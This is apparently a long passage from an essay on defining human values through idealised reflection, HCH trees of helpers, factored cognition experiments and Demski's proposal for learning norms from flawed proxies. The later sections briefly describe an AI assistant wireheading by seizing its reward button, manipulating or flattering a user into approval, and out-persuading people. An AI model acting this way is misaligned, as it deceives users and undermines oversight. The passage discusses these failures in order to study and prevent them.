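Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training protects people from effects of this kind. In a 2012 study, they gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. In one pair of puzzles, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you intervene. In one version you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think diverting is more acceptable, but people who read about pushing first tend to judge diverting more harshly.

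The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as it did everyone else. It also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. This is awkward for Rawls's reflective equilibrium, since two philosophers could follow the method faithfully and settle on different principles because they read the cases in a different order.

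In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a second study, in which they made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. The delay didn't reduce the effects, and neither did familiarity with the puzzles, expertise on the issues, or a prior opinion that the participant considered stable.

These results are worrying, but a short pause in an online survey is very different from 500 years of deliberation. An order effect can also be a sign of learning. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that reading the first case may give people a reason to see the second differently, although we still wouldn't know which order is better to learn from. In 2016 Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed studies of wording and order and estimated that about 80% of moral judgements stayed the same. That is fairly reliable for a single judgement, but if a theory rests on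 ten judgements, each with an independent 20% chance of changing, the chance that all ten stay the same is only about 11%.

### Talking it over

Christiano's simulated person thinks alone, but people influence each other in Yudkowsky's proposal and in the long reflection. Real discussions have moved people in both directions.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In small groups, people from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder groups had become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. People within each group agreed more, but the two cities were further apart. If we had watched only one city, we might have concluded that discussion was leading people towards the truth.

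James Fishkin and colleagues found the opposite with a different format. In 2019 they invited more than 500 American voters to spend a long weekend in Texas discussing policy in mixed groups, with moderators, balanced briefing papers and experts to question. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided them. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with several thousand people in which an AI system drafted statements of common ground and revised them after criticism. Participants often moved closer in their views, and they preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators.

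So the organisers of a discussion have some control over whether it brings people together. This is good for politics, but the views people converge on may not be any better. Mixed groups with good briefing papers seem to test an opinion more fairly than a group that already shares it, and most of us would trust the mixed groups more. But in preferring them we have already judged, before any reflection begins, what good reflection involves.

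A weaker kind of agreement may also be useful. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that deliberation can bring people closer to agreeing on what the choice is about, even when they still want different things. If everybody orders the options along the same line and likes options less the further they are from a favourite point, majority votes cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three advisers in the table would not need to agree on the best life if they could agree on a single scale from quiet to adventurous.

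### One argument against many values

Evolutionary debunking arguments could change a large share of a person's values at once because they concern where values come from, whereas most arguments challenge only a few values at a time.

Sharon Street published a well-known version of this argument in 2006. Natural selection favoured ancestors who looked after their children, returned favours and punished cheats, so it isn't surprising that we think these things are good. Charles Darwin had suggested that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If moral truths exist independently of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce to also be the true ones.

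If the simulated person read this argument in year 200, he could reasonably respond in at least three ways. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to cast doubt on partiality towards one's own family, but think that concern for everyone's good survives the argument because selection wouldn't have favoured it directly. If he agrees with them, he may stop thinking that his daughter matters more than a stranger. Street herself rejects the assumption that moral truths are independent of us. If he agrees with her, he can go on loving his daughter as before, since his values never had to match anything outside him. Or he may decide that the argument undermines everything he values and become a nihilist.

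He has the same facts about evolution in all three cases, but he gives different weight to a value's origin as a reason to doubt it. This difference alone could make two idealised versions of him disagree completely. In 2011 Guy Kahane argued that evolutionary arguments against our values assume there is an independent truth about value that evolution could have led us away from. People who define values by reflection often deny that there is such a truth, so it is unclear why the evolutionary origin of their values should trouble their ideal selves. But they do want the would-be surgeon to reconsider her ambition, so they need to explain why a desire is discredited if it comes from a wish to impress her father but not if it comes from natural selection.

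### A watch that makes the time

David Enoch turned this tension into a general challenge in "Why Idealize?" (2005). It makes sense to check your watch's battery, because a watch with a good battery is more likely to show the right time. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, replacing the battery would be pointless, since a slow watch would be as correct as a fast one.

Enoch thinks that if an independent truth about value existed, we would have good reason to consult a calm and well-informed version of a person, who would be more likely to find it. He thinks people who ground values in our attitudes can't give this reason, because if a person's attitudes create her values, her present attitudes ought to do just as well.

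*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes several defences of idealising that Enoch considers. One is that idealised desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that a theory needs some reason behind it beyond giving the right answers. Another is that people already trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to discover. He concedes that a philosopher who openly proposes to replace our ordinary idea of value with a better one can give a reason for idealising. Sobel notes that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

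Sobel's own answer is simpler: information helps a person form a desire for a thing as it really is. If you have never tasted pineapple, your lack of interest in it doesn't show that you wouldn't benefit from eating it. Someone testing which ice cream you like best might ask you to rinse your mouth between flavours so that lingering tastes, such as toothpaste, don't affect your judgement. They could do this without believing that some flavour is best independently of your tastes. Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted full information to rig the results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

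Enoch was not convinced, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems to justify correcting Fred's mistake about the box, but it gives less support to the other improvements that philosophers tend to add. The angry squash player already knows what hitting his opponent would be like, so preferring his calm self needs a different justification. So does making people more consistent or more empathetic.

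Using a person's actual attitudes instead isn't attractive either. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken about it and would have no reason to think further.

### Choosing whom to trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was sympathetic to defining values by idealised attitudes, but in 2021 he described three problems with it that bothered him: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. He starts by contrasting people with a robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in its program. We could make the robot cleverer while checking that its goal stayed the same. A person has no such written goal to check, so a procedure for idealising her has to produce her values from conflicting feelings, habits and opinions.

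Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has understood something precious or gone badly wrong, and he isn't sure that the question has an answer.

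A less exotic case is a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would say that it had opened his eyes, but beforehand he might call it brainwashing. Whether he "really" values other people could depend on whether the ideal procedure includes this novel.

Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three ways to do it. We could choose it without consulting the person, but then our own preferences for calm or empathy would influence the choice. We could use her present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict, and they would become the only views of hers that could never be wrong. (Shah raised much the same objection to asking people how they want to reflect.) Or we could use the views she would have after idealisation, but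 that is circular, like telling a committee to choose its voting system with the best voting system. Some procedures would lead her to approve of the procedure she had gone through, but that proves little, as we saw with the cult recruit.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years while another ten approve each step, and he still wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or add a third group to supervise the second.

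The third problem, passivity, concerns how the ideal person would make up her mind. Suppose she believes she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, that means she should do whatever she would do in her current situation. This doesn't help her decide, so at some point she has to stop predicting herself and choose.

Carlsmith concludes that deciding which process to trust is partly an act of self-creation. Hypothetical selves can be advisers, and he would listen carefully to some of them, but none has authority over him unless he grants it. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be a villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every process led to it.

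This is a persuasive account of how thoughtful people use imaginary advisers. It is less clear what would make one act of self-creation better than another, and Carlsmith says he hasn't worked this out. One reader objected that nobody chooses advisers from a neutral position, because the person choosing is already the product of accidents. And if a person's values partly depend on choices she hasn't yet made, someone acting on her behalf can't discover them by predicting her more accurately, and may end up making those choices for her.

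### Living with more than one answer

Different idealisations might disagree about a lot but still agree on some things. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, or fill the universe with helium. One option, then, is to act only on what nearly all reasonable idealisations agree on. This resembles the earlier treatment of the dieter with no precise weight for health.

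Looking for agreement among idealised versions of a person works best for avoiding disasters. If 99 out of 100 idealised versions of a woman object to being tortured, we needn't worry much about the hundredth. But if 55 favour law and 45 favour philosophy, she learns very little about which to choose. Someone must also decide which versions are reasonable enough to count. Including brainwashed versions would leave almost nothing that all of them agreed on, while including only versions who think like us would produce agreement mainly because of how we selected them.

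Another response is to accept that several answers are permissible. A commenter on Gwern's post argued that a theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" needn't settle every borderline case. If some well-informed versions of you recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither is better. You could then choose either without making a mistake, though the choice may still be hard.

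Some people would act as if reflection converges anyway. They reason that if it does, they will be glad they waited for the answer, and if it doesn't, they have lost nothing because no answer is better than any other. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that this argument works only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone who already cares deeply about animals could lose something she thinks worth fighting for if she defers to a procedure that happens to make her stop caring.

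The most ambitious reply is that moral facts exist and that careful people would move towards them from different starting points. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that this explains why many societies have turned against slavery, torture and the subordination of women. That trend is real evidence, but trade, education and imitation could also explain it. People might also converge because they share a biology, as members of another species presumably could.

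Moral facts also wouldn't guarantee agreement. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Street has argued that another community could use its word for "good" to pick out a different property, with "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" to settle whose use is better. Two reflecting civilisations might then each discover many truths about what they call good and still want different things. So far, even people who share a language and have spent their careers on these questions only partly agree. In a 2020 survey of nearly 1,800 philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral facts, but support for each of the three main families of moral theory was below 40%.

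## Could a short reflection with a great deal of help do instead?

Someone who reflects for only an hour is unlikely to go mad, and her values won't drift far, but she also won't make much progress on a hard moral question. Christiano proposed giving her an enormous number of helpers who share her values because they are copies of her.

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He knew of no better way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems. As with his simulated person, the definition can be useful without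 anyone building the endless tree of copies.

### Hugh's father

Suppose Hugh's father has dementia and wants to stay in his own house, where Hugh's sister looks after him. Hugh has an hour to decide whether it would be right to move him into a care home against his will. He asks the machine five questions:

1. What would my father's days be like in each place?
2. How much should his present wishes count, given his dementia?
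3. What did he want before he became ill?
4. What do we owe my sister?
5. What am I overlooking?

A separate copy of Hugh gets each question and has an hour to answer it. The copy with the second question finds it too hard, so he asks five of his own:

- Does my father understand what he is refusing?
- When is it clearly right to overrule someone for his own good?
- If his earlier and present wishes conflict, which should count?
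- If he would be glad of the move afterwards, does that justify it?
- What is the best argument for leaving him where he is?

One of these copies might reply that a man who would rather risk a fall than leave his garden understands his choice quite well, but a man who thinks his late wife is upstairs may not. The copy above him combines the five replies into an answer about the father's wishes, and Hugh combines that with the other four answers.

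If all five copies on the first level ask five questions each, the tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 people, including Hugh. With ten levels below him, it contains about 12.2 million people, who together do nearly 1,400 years of thinking, compared with the simulated person's 500. Yet nobody works for longer than an hour, so the copies have little time to tire or to drift from Hugh's present values.

A reader asked how the questions ever come to an end. Another replied that it depends on what Hugh does. He eventually gets answers back if he answers the questions he can and splits the rest into easier ones. If he passes every question on unchanged, nobody works on it, and the definition doesn't determine an answer, because "yes" at every level is consistent with it and so is "no". Christiano accepted that HCH has more than one solution when questions can lead back to themselves, and that somebody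 would need to rule out the bad ones.

### Knowing what to ask

Demski objects that people have only a limited ability to turn such help into philosophical progress. Hugh has millions of helpers, but he still has to think of good questions and understand the replies within his hour.

This is no obstacle for some problems, because Hugh knows how to divide them before he starts. An earlier essay by Christiano, *Implementing our considered judgment*, uses the example of chess. To find out whether White can force a win, Hugh asks about the position after each possible move, and his copies do the same until they reach checkmate. Even if he is a poor player, the tree can play perfectly. Choosing where to live would also suit the tree, since one copy could check the schools in a neighbourhood and another the house prices.

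Philosophical problems often have no obvious division into parts. The would-be surgeon who wants to impress her father needs to ask about her father, and she may never think to. She could ask what she is overlooking, as Hugh did, and one of her copies might suggest it. But this works only if the copies can think of things that she can't, and each copy has the same mind as she does and the same hour to think.

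Christiano's essay gives the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgement about political economy would be no better than her first reaction, however many copies of herself she consulted. He thinks adults may be different because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this?" There may be a threshold of ability above which a person with enough help can work out almost anything. If there isn't, the four-year-old's failure suggests that we would fail too. His early version gave each copy a few days. He admits that a few seconds would be too short, but nobody knows whether an hour is enough.

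### Learning a subject in pieces

Some insights may need one person to absorb a subject over years. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked Christiano what the tree could do if it had ten levels and each copy of the person worked for a day and asked ten questions. Such a tree would have about 1.1 billion copies doing three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from "no calculus to general relativity", provided that the copies could pass around references to long documents, but said that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. A copy could get others to do his calculations, but he would still have to notice that he needed calculus.

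Defenders of HCH reply that anyone who thinks for a hundred years also splits problems into parts and chooses each question in light of the last answer. This is true, but the person thinking also changes over that time. After ten years of physics she sees at once that some approaches are hopeless, and she couldn't write down everything she has learned for a colleague who has only an hour. Moral understanding may not fit into a written answer either, as Hitchens's experience of waterboarding suggests.

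Some people doubt this because of their experience at work. One engineer writes that ten people can design a better product than any one of them could, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until they all understand most of the project. He thinks replacing them with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would be a disaster. Others reply that companies do split up large projects successfully, and that copies of Hugh would have no office politics. But the absence of office politics wouldn't give each copy time to learn what the others know.

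### The same mistake at every level

Suppose each of the 31 people has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and any one mistake makes the final answer wrong. The answer is then right 73% of the time. With five levels below Hugh there are 3,906 people, and the chance that none of them makes a mistake is practically zero. EleutherAI, a group that studies language models, found that an early model made more mistakes on nested sums as the nesting got deeper, and noted that a single wrong step makes the result wrong.

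Copies can check each other. If three copies answer each question independently and the majority answer is used, the chance of error at each step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the small tree is right about 99% of the time. *Implementing our considered judgment* compares this to running a computer with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether the checks remove more errors than they add.

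As with separate runs of a long reflection, voting doesn't help with mistakes that all the copies make. If Hugh takes it for granted that daughters should look after their parents, the copy who considers what he owes his sister will assume it too, and so will the copies who check that answer.

A bigger tree also has more chances to produce something persuasive and wrong. Christiano warns about this for searches through every possible argument. Suppose a search turns up 1,000 arguments, of which ten are sound. If Hugh is convinced by all ten and by 2% of the others, about 20 of the 30 arguments that convince him are unsound. In the worst case, an answer might spread through the tree by persuading whoever reads it to pass it on. Christiano doubts that such an answer exists, and hopes that very careful scrutiny would catch anything similar.

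Demski also complains that if we noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, we would have no systematic way to correct it. A friend could warn Hugh about his assumption before he begins, and every copy would then have heard the warning. But the warning would address only that flaw, and the copies would be no better at finding others like it.

A commenter replied that HCH can already correct itself if the tree is deep enough, each person has enough time, and ordinary language can express whatever they need to say. Before relying on a claim, Hugh could ask how far to believe it, and some of his copies could work out how to weigh evidence in general. Demski agreed that HCH can take questions about its own methods, and questions about those questions, but said they help only to the extent that the person uses them. The commenter's reply is convincing for flaws that Hugh would recognise once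 a copy pointed them out, but less convincing for flaws he would defend, because his copies would defend them too.

### Programmers and film reviews

Factored cognition is solving a problem by splitting it into parts that people can work on without seeing the whole. The research organisation Ought tested it on real people.

In 2018 it recruited 103 programmers for a relay. Each spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone new. A puzzle would have taken one person alone 20 to 90 minutes. The group started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. One participant sometimes received ten pages of notes and had time only to read them. On one puzzle, nobody in the rest of a chain of 41 people corrected a mistake in a single line of code. The players were inexperienced and many puzzles got little attention, so this was hardly a fair trial, but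 it shows how much time people can lose catching up.

The later experiment was closer to HCH. Ought (2020) asked people who had read a film review to make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and to support the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Someone else who had read the review added quotations against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument, and a claim was accepted only if every step looked sound.

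Without evidence, the judges did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 11 of the 49 claims, and ten of those were true. It also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so its overall accuracy was 69%. Ought picked the most favourable way of combining the judgements after seeing the data, and two other ways gave 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

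With one way of combining the judgements, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that an important piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad the film had spread, but because of its artistic treatment of history. Each supporting point looked reasonable, and nobody could show what was missing by quoting a sentence. Moral arguments can have the same kind of gap, and there is no review to check them against.

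Ought hoped that deeper trees and better instructions would help. Its results are little evidence that an ordinary person can use a tree well without a lot of practice, though they don't show that factored cognition is impossible.

### Help from a machine

Anyone building HCH would have to replace the copies with a machine's predictions of what the copies would say. People can already get a cruder form of this help by asking a chatbot, but a chatbot isn't a copy of them and may not share their values.

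Such help can improve people's judgement. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tried a similar method on disputed claims about COVID-19, on which many people had firm opinions. Judges who heard from two opposing AI advisers were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard from one. The method also helped people who were sceptical of mainstream views, though less than it helped people who shared them. These results are encouraging for questions of fact, but researchers can't score a judge's answer about Hugh's father in the same way.

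A helper can also change someone's mind without improving it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. People in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

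The persuaders argued for positions fixed in advance, so we can't tell from these shifts whether anyone's opinion improved. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so the effect went beyond opinions.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that also found that factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual, though studies of tailoring have had mixed results.

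This is a problem for a person with one hour and a vast amount of help, because a good adviser would also give her many relevant facts. She can't check them all, and she may not be able to tell whether she is learning or being steered. Slowing the helpers down would give her more time to check, but less of the help that was supposed to replace centuries of thought.

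## How could values be learned from many flawed proxies?

Choices, expectations, long reflection and a tree of helpers are all evidence of what a person values, but each is sometimes wrong. Demski proposes that people give a machine several of these proxies, rather than look for one that is always right. They would explain what is wrong with each, watch how the machine reasons about the flaws, and criticise that reasoning too. The machine would then try to generalise from the proxies and criticisms to what people were trying to convey with them. For example, people might describe idealised deliberation, mention that someone who deliberates for too long could go mad, discuss what that madness would look like, and object if the machine seemed to draw the wrong lesson.

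Demski accepts that this approach would never fully specify what people value. He hopes the machine's uncertainty about values would eventually resemble our own so closely that further explanation would make little difference.

### Learning English

His model, described in *Learning Normativity* (2020), is the way people learn a language. A child learning English gets most of her evidence from hearing people talk, but people make slips, and she has to learn not to copy them. Adults correct her, though some of their corrections are wrong. Teachers can give her rules, but nobody knows a complete set, and most children are fluent before anyone teaches them grammar. Nearly everyone learns to speak, even though usage, correction and rules are only evidence about correct English and none of them defines it.

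A learner of this kind can also do better than its teachers. People are better at recognising mistakes than at avoiding them, which is why it helps to read over a draft. Demski thinks we could tell if a machine wrote better than any person, because its spelling would be immaculate and its arguments clear and correct. A perfect imitator wouldn't write that well, because it would copy our errors.

Demski calls what the child learns a norm, a term that covers how to think as well as how to behave. Norms emerge from complicated negotiations between many people, so they need not maximise any particular set of values. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) also starts from norms. She argues that developers should design AI systems that fit in with a society's shared norms and adapt when those norms change, and should stop trying to extract people's preferences and build them into AI.

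In a 2021 review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy objected that English has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and people often insist on a rule mainly to signal their social position. A machine could outdo people at many kinds of writing without getting closer to one ideal. This is true, and values probably vary even more than language. But the analogy can survive without a single ideal, because it requires only that some usages are mistakes by the standards of the people concerned, and that no list of rules or sample of speech settles which ones. Another reader suggested that rules fall short only because languages keep changing. Demski replied that even if English stopped changing today, we still couldn't write down all its rules.

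### A nurse's weekends

Suppose Nadia, a nurse with two young sons, has a digital assistant that answers requests for her. Her hospital often offers her extra weekend shifts, and the assistant has to decide which to accept. It has three proxies for what she wants:

| Proxy | Evidence | What it suggests | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | She accepted 20 of the last 30 shifts | Accept | Her manager often asks in front of her colleagues |
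| Stated wishes | She says she wants weekends with her sons | Refuse | She mostly says so to her mother, who thinks she works too much |
| Imagined reflection | A model of Nadia with years to think gives up nursing to paint | Refuse, and resign | The imagined Nadia never worries about rent |

If the assistant treats any one of these proxies as final, it will inherit that proxy's mistakes. It also can't average them, because it isn't clear what lies halfway between accepting a shift and resigning.

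On Demski's proposal, Nadia would tell the assistant about the flaws. She says she accepted 12 of the 20 shifts because her manager pressured her. The assistant might then conclude that choices made under pressure never count. But it would then also discount her decision to have her sons vaccinated, which a doctor had to talk her into and which she is glad she made. When Nadia sees this, she explains that the doctor was thinking of the boys and the manager of his rota.

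The assistant could now check whether the person applying the pressure had something to gain. That would help in cases Nadia never mentioned, such as when a salesman got her to join an expensive gym. The rule isn't perfect, because a sister who badly wants Nadia's company on holiday may also be right that Nadia needs a holiday. Nadia can point that out too. She never has to define her values. The assistant might end up refusing most shifts, accepting some when money is short, and asking her about painting before doing anything as drastic as resigning for her.

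### Feedback that may be wrong

Demski turned the proposal into three main requirements, each with two more attached. The first is to treat no feedback as perfect. Machine-learning researchers often treat one source of data as a "gold standard", good enough to count as the truth for their purposes. No such source exists for values, so the machine must be able to decide later that something it was told was wrong.

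Part of the solution is to let people give uncertain feedback. Suppose Nadia says she would probably rather have Saturday off. The assistant could use Jeffrey's rule, as in the example of the voice on the record, and set its credence that she wants Saturday off to 80%. But then somebody has to decide that 80% is right, given everything else the assistant knows. Demski prefers virtual evidence, which specifies only how strongly the remark counts as evidence. If Nadia is four times as likely to say this when she wants Saturday off as when she doesn't, a credence of 50% rises to 80%, and a credence of 20% rises to 50%. An equally strong remark in the other direction would undo the change.

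This works well for occasional mistakes but badly for systematic ones. The machine also needs what Demski calls reinterpretable feedback, so that it can learn that a whole class of remarks doesn't mean what it seemed to mean. For example, a person's judgements may be worse just before lunch. "Weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes means "bad", and people who say they don't understand an idea often mean that they disagree with it. The categories people use may also need revising, but a machine that decides "fruit" and "vegetable" are poor categories shouldn't throw away everything it learned from people who used them.

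Nadia's 20 acceptances and 10 refusals look like a preference for working. Once the assistant learns about the manager, 12 of the acceptances become very weak evidence of what she prefers, which leaves 8 acceptances against 10 refusals. The assistant can make this correction only if it recorded what she did separately from its first interpretation of it.

The researcher John Wentworth suggested starting from the fact that people who give feedback are trying to communicate. His example was the game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that points to several words on the table. "Blue" could mean sky and sapphire, or sky and water. But someone who meant sky and water would probably have said "weather", so sky and sapphire is the better guess. A machine could interpret feedback by comparing what a person said with what she would have said if she had meant something else.

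Demski agreed that his design lacked this, but he didn't want to build in one model of communication, because the machine might never get beyond it. Wentworth suggested that the machine could treat its own program as another message from its designers, and so recognise a bug as something they hadn't meant. Demski thought this would be very difficult, and Wentworth largely agreed that nobody had a theory of how it would work.

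### No final formula

The second requirement is to treat no loss function as perfect. A loss function is a formula that scores a machine's errors, and training makes that score as low as possible. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) describes the danger as a misunderstanding in which the person who writes the formula means it as a rough guide to what is good, but the machine treats it as an exact definition.

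Designers could try to avoid the problem by having the machine learn what Nadia values. But the learning needs a formula, which can also be wrong. If the formula equates her values with whatever she approves of, the machine can score well by manipulating her. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the machine also can't tell from her behaviour alone which of her choices were mistakes. The designers could have the machine learn how to learn, but that would need another formula, and so on without end.

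Demski thinks that each step still gains something, because people have useful things to say at each level:

| Level | What Nadia might say |
|---|---|
| What to do | "Turn down Saturday's shift." |
| What she values | "The boys matter more to me than the overtime." |
| How to learn what she values | "Ignore what I agreed to in front of my manager." |
| How to learn from advice like that | "Don't ignore every choice that someone pushed me into." |

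He therefore wants the machine to learn at all levels, so that every formula can be corrected. But there are infinitely many levels, and Nadia will run out of things to say after a few, so the machine must share what it learns between them. A preference for simple explanations and some suspicion of people who have something to gain are useful at every level. Without sharing, the machine would stay very uncertain about the higher levels. This would limit its learning at the lower ones, because it can't learn much from evidence without knowing how to treat it.

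Demski accepts that a learner needs some fixed machinery. He compares it to the hardware of a programmable computer, which doesn't change but puts few limits on what programs can do. He wants this fixed core to leave the learner free to revise how it selects hypotheses.

### Criticising the reasoning

The third requirement is feedback on how the machine reaches its answers. Suppose Nadia trains the assistant by pressing a button whenever a weekend has gone well, but presses it by mistake after 5 of 100 bad weekends. The hypothesis that she rewards good weekends gets those five cases wrong, while the hypothesis that reward comes from the button gets every case right. A machine that judges hypotheses only by their accuracy will favour the second, and may then try to press the button itself or trick Nadia into pressing it. Taking control of one's own reward signal is called wireheading.

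More button presses won't help, because every press fits the second hypothesis perfectly. Nadia needs to be able to tell the machine not to interpret her approval that way, even though the hypothesis predicts well. The hypothesis that she wants whatever she says she wants has a similar problem. It can accurately predict her future feedback, but it treats anything she can be talked into as something she wanted all along. When a reader asked Demski for a source for the claim that ordinary feedback can't fix these problems, he said he hadn't found one and offered a similar argument.

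Nadia's feedback must also reach every part of the process, including the part of the machine that receives her criticisms and uses them to correct the rest. Otherwise, that part may have flaws she can't correct. And the machine must generalise from her criticisms, because she can't inspect every line of reasoning.

Demski lists several obstacles that would remain even if a machine met all these requirements. People would need powerful tools to see what the machine was thinking. The machine would have to start out fairly benign, since a hostile one could twist any criticism to suit itself. It might also have to run a dangerous hypothesis to evaluate it, and the hypothesis could do damage while running even if the machine gave it low credence.

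### Why deleting a bad hypothesis isn't enough

Bayesian learning is the obvious way to handle uncertainty about values. The machine gives each hypothesis a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Nadia can then tell the machine to delete any hypothesis she dislikes, so criticising its reasoning seems easy.

Suppose the assistant gives a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that she wants whatever she can be persuaded to approve of. It gives another 0.2 to a close relative, that she wants whatever she can be flattered into approving of, and 0.6 to everything else. Nadia finds the first hypothesis and deletes it. The remaining weights add up to 0.8, so the machine divides them by 0.8 to make them add up to 1 again:

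| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she can be persuaded to approve of | 0.20 | 0 |
| Whatever she can be flattered into approving of | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Nadia's objection to persuasion applies equally to flattery, but the machine now gives the flattery hypothesis more weight than before. Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. Deleting a program gives more weight to its relatives, the programs that begin with the same code, although one might hope the deletion would count against them.

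We could add a second part that learns which hypotheses people reject. If it halved the weight of the flattery hypothesis because of the resemblance, the new weight would be 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. But this second part would have its own hypotheses about what makes a hypothesis bad, and some of those could be as dangerous as the ones it evaluates.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* therefore suggests using each hypothesis to evaluate the others and itself. How far to trust a hypothesis can then depend on how far you already trust it. If a new observation made one hypothesis less credible, any hypothesis that the first one had supported would also lose support, even if the observation had nothing to do with the second. This seems to conflict with Bayes's rule, and it isn't clear what should replace it.

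A reader thought a few people working part-time could solve this in a few years. The reader suggested that the machine might keep a log of its thoughts, and that one component might read the log and modify the system, occasionally including itself. Demski agreed that this obstacle alone might not take years to overcome. He thinks the difficulty is that each requirement may have an easy solution that doesn't work with the others.

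### Choosing from the best tenth

To show that the requirements weren't impossible, Demski tried to build a design around Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a way of using a scoring rule without trusting it completely.

Suppose the assistant wants to plan a holiday for Nadia and starts with 10,000 plans of the sort that ordinary people make. Ten of them (0.1%) would be disastrous. The assistant scores every plan by how much it expects Nadia to like it, but the scores are imperfect. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it may well pick a disaster, because a flaw in the scoring can put a disastrous plan at the top. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the 1,000 plans with the highest scores. Even if all ten disasters are among them, the chance of picking one is only 1%.

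In general, if a fraction c of the original options are disastrous and the quantilizer chooses from the top fraction q, the risk is at most c/q:

| Choose from the top | Number of plans | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |

This limit holds however bad the scoring rule is, but Nadia gets a plan that scores fairly well instead of the one that scores best. The limit depends on the original plans being as safe as we thought. If 1% of them are disastrous, choosing from the top tenth could carry a 10% risk of disaster.

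### Quantilizers all the way up

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a set of mostly safe options. People could get the scoring rule, the set of options or the fraction wrong, so Demski wanted the machine to learn all three. In his first version of recursive quantilizers, each candidate contains an answer for the user and a proposal for each of the three. The machine draws three candidates at random and takes the scoring rule from one, the safe options from another and the fraction from the third. It uses these to choose a new candidate, and repeats the process until it has a new population. It then builds further populations in the same way, each from the last, until more rounds make no difference. The user gets the answer from one of the final candidates.

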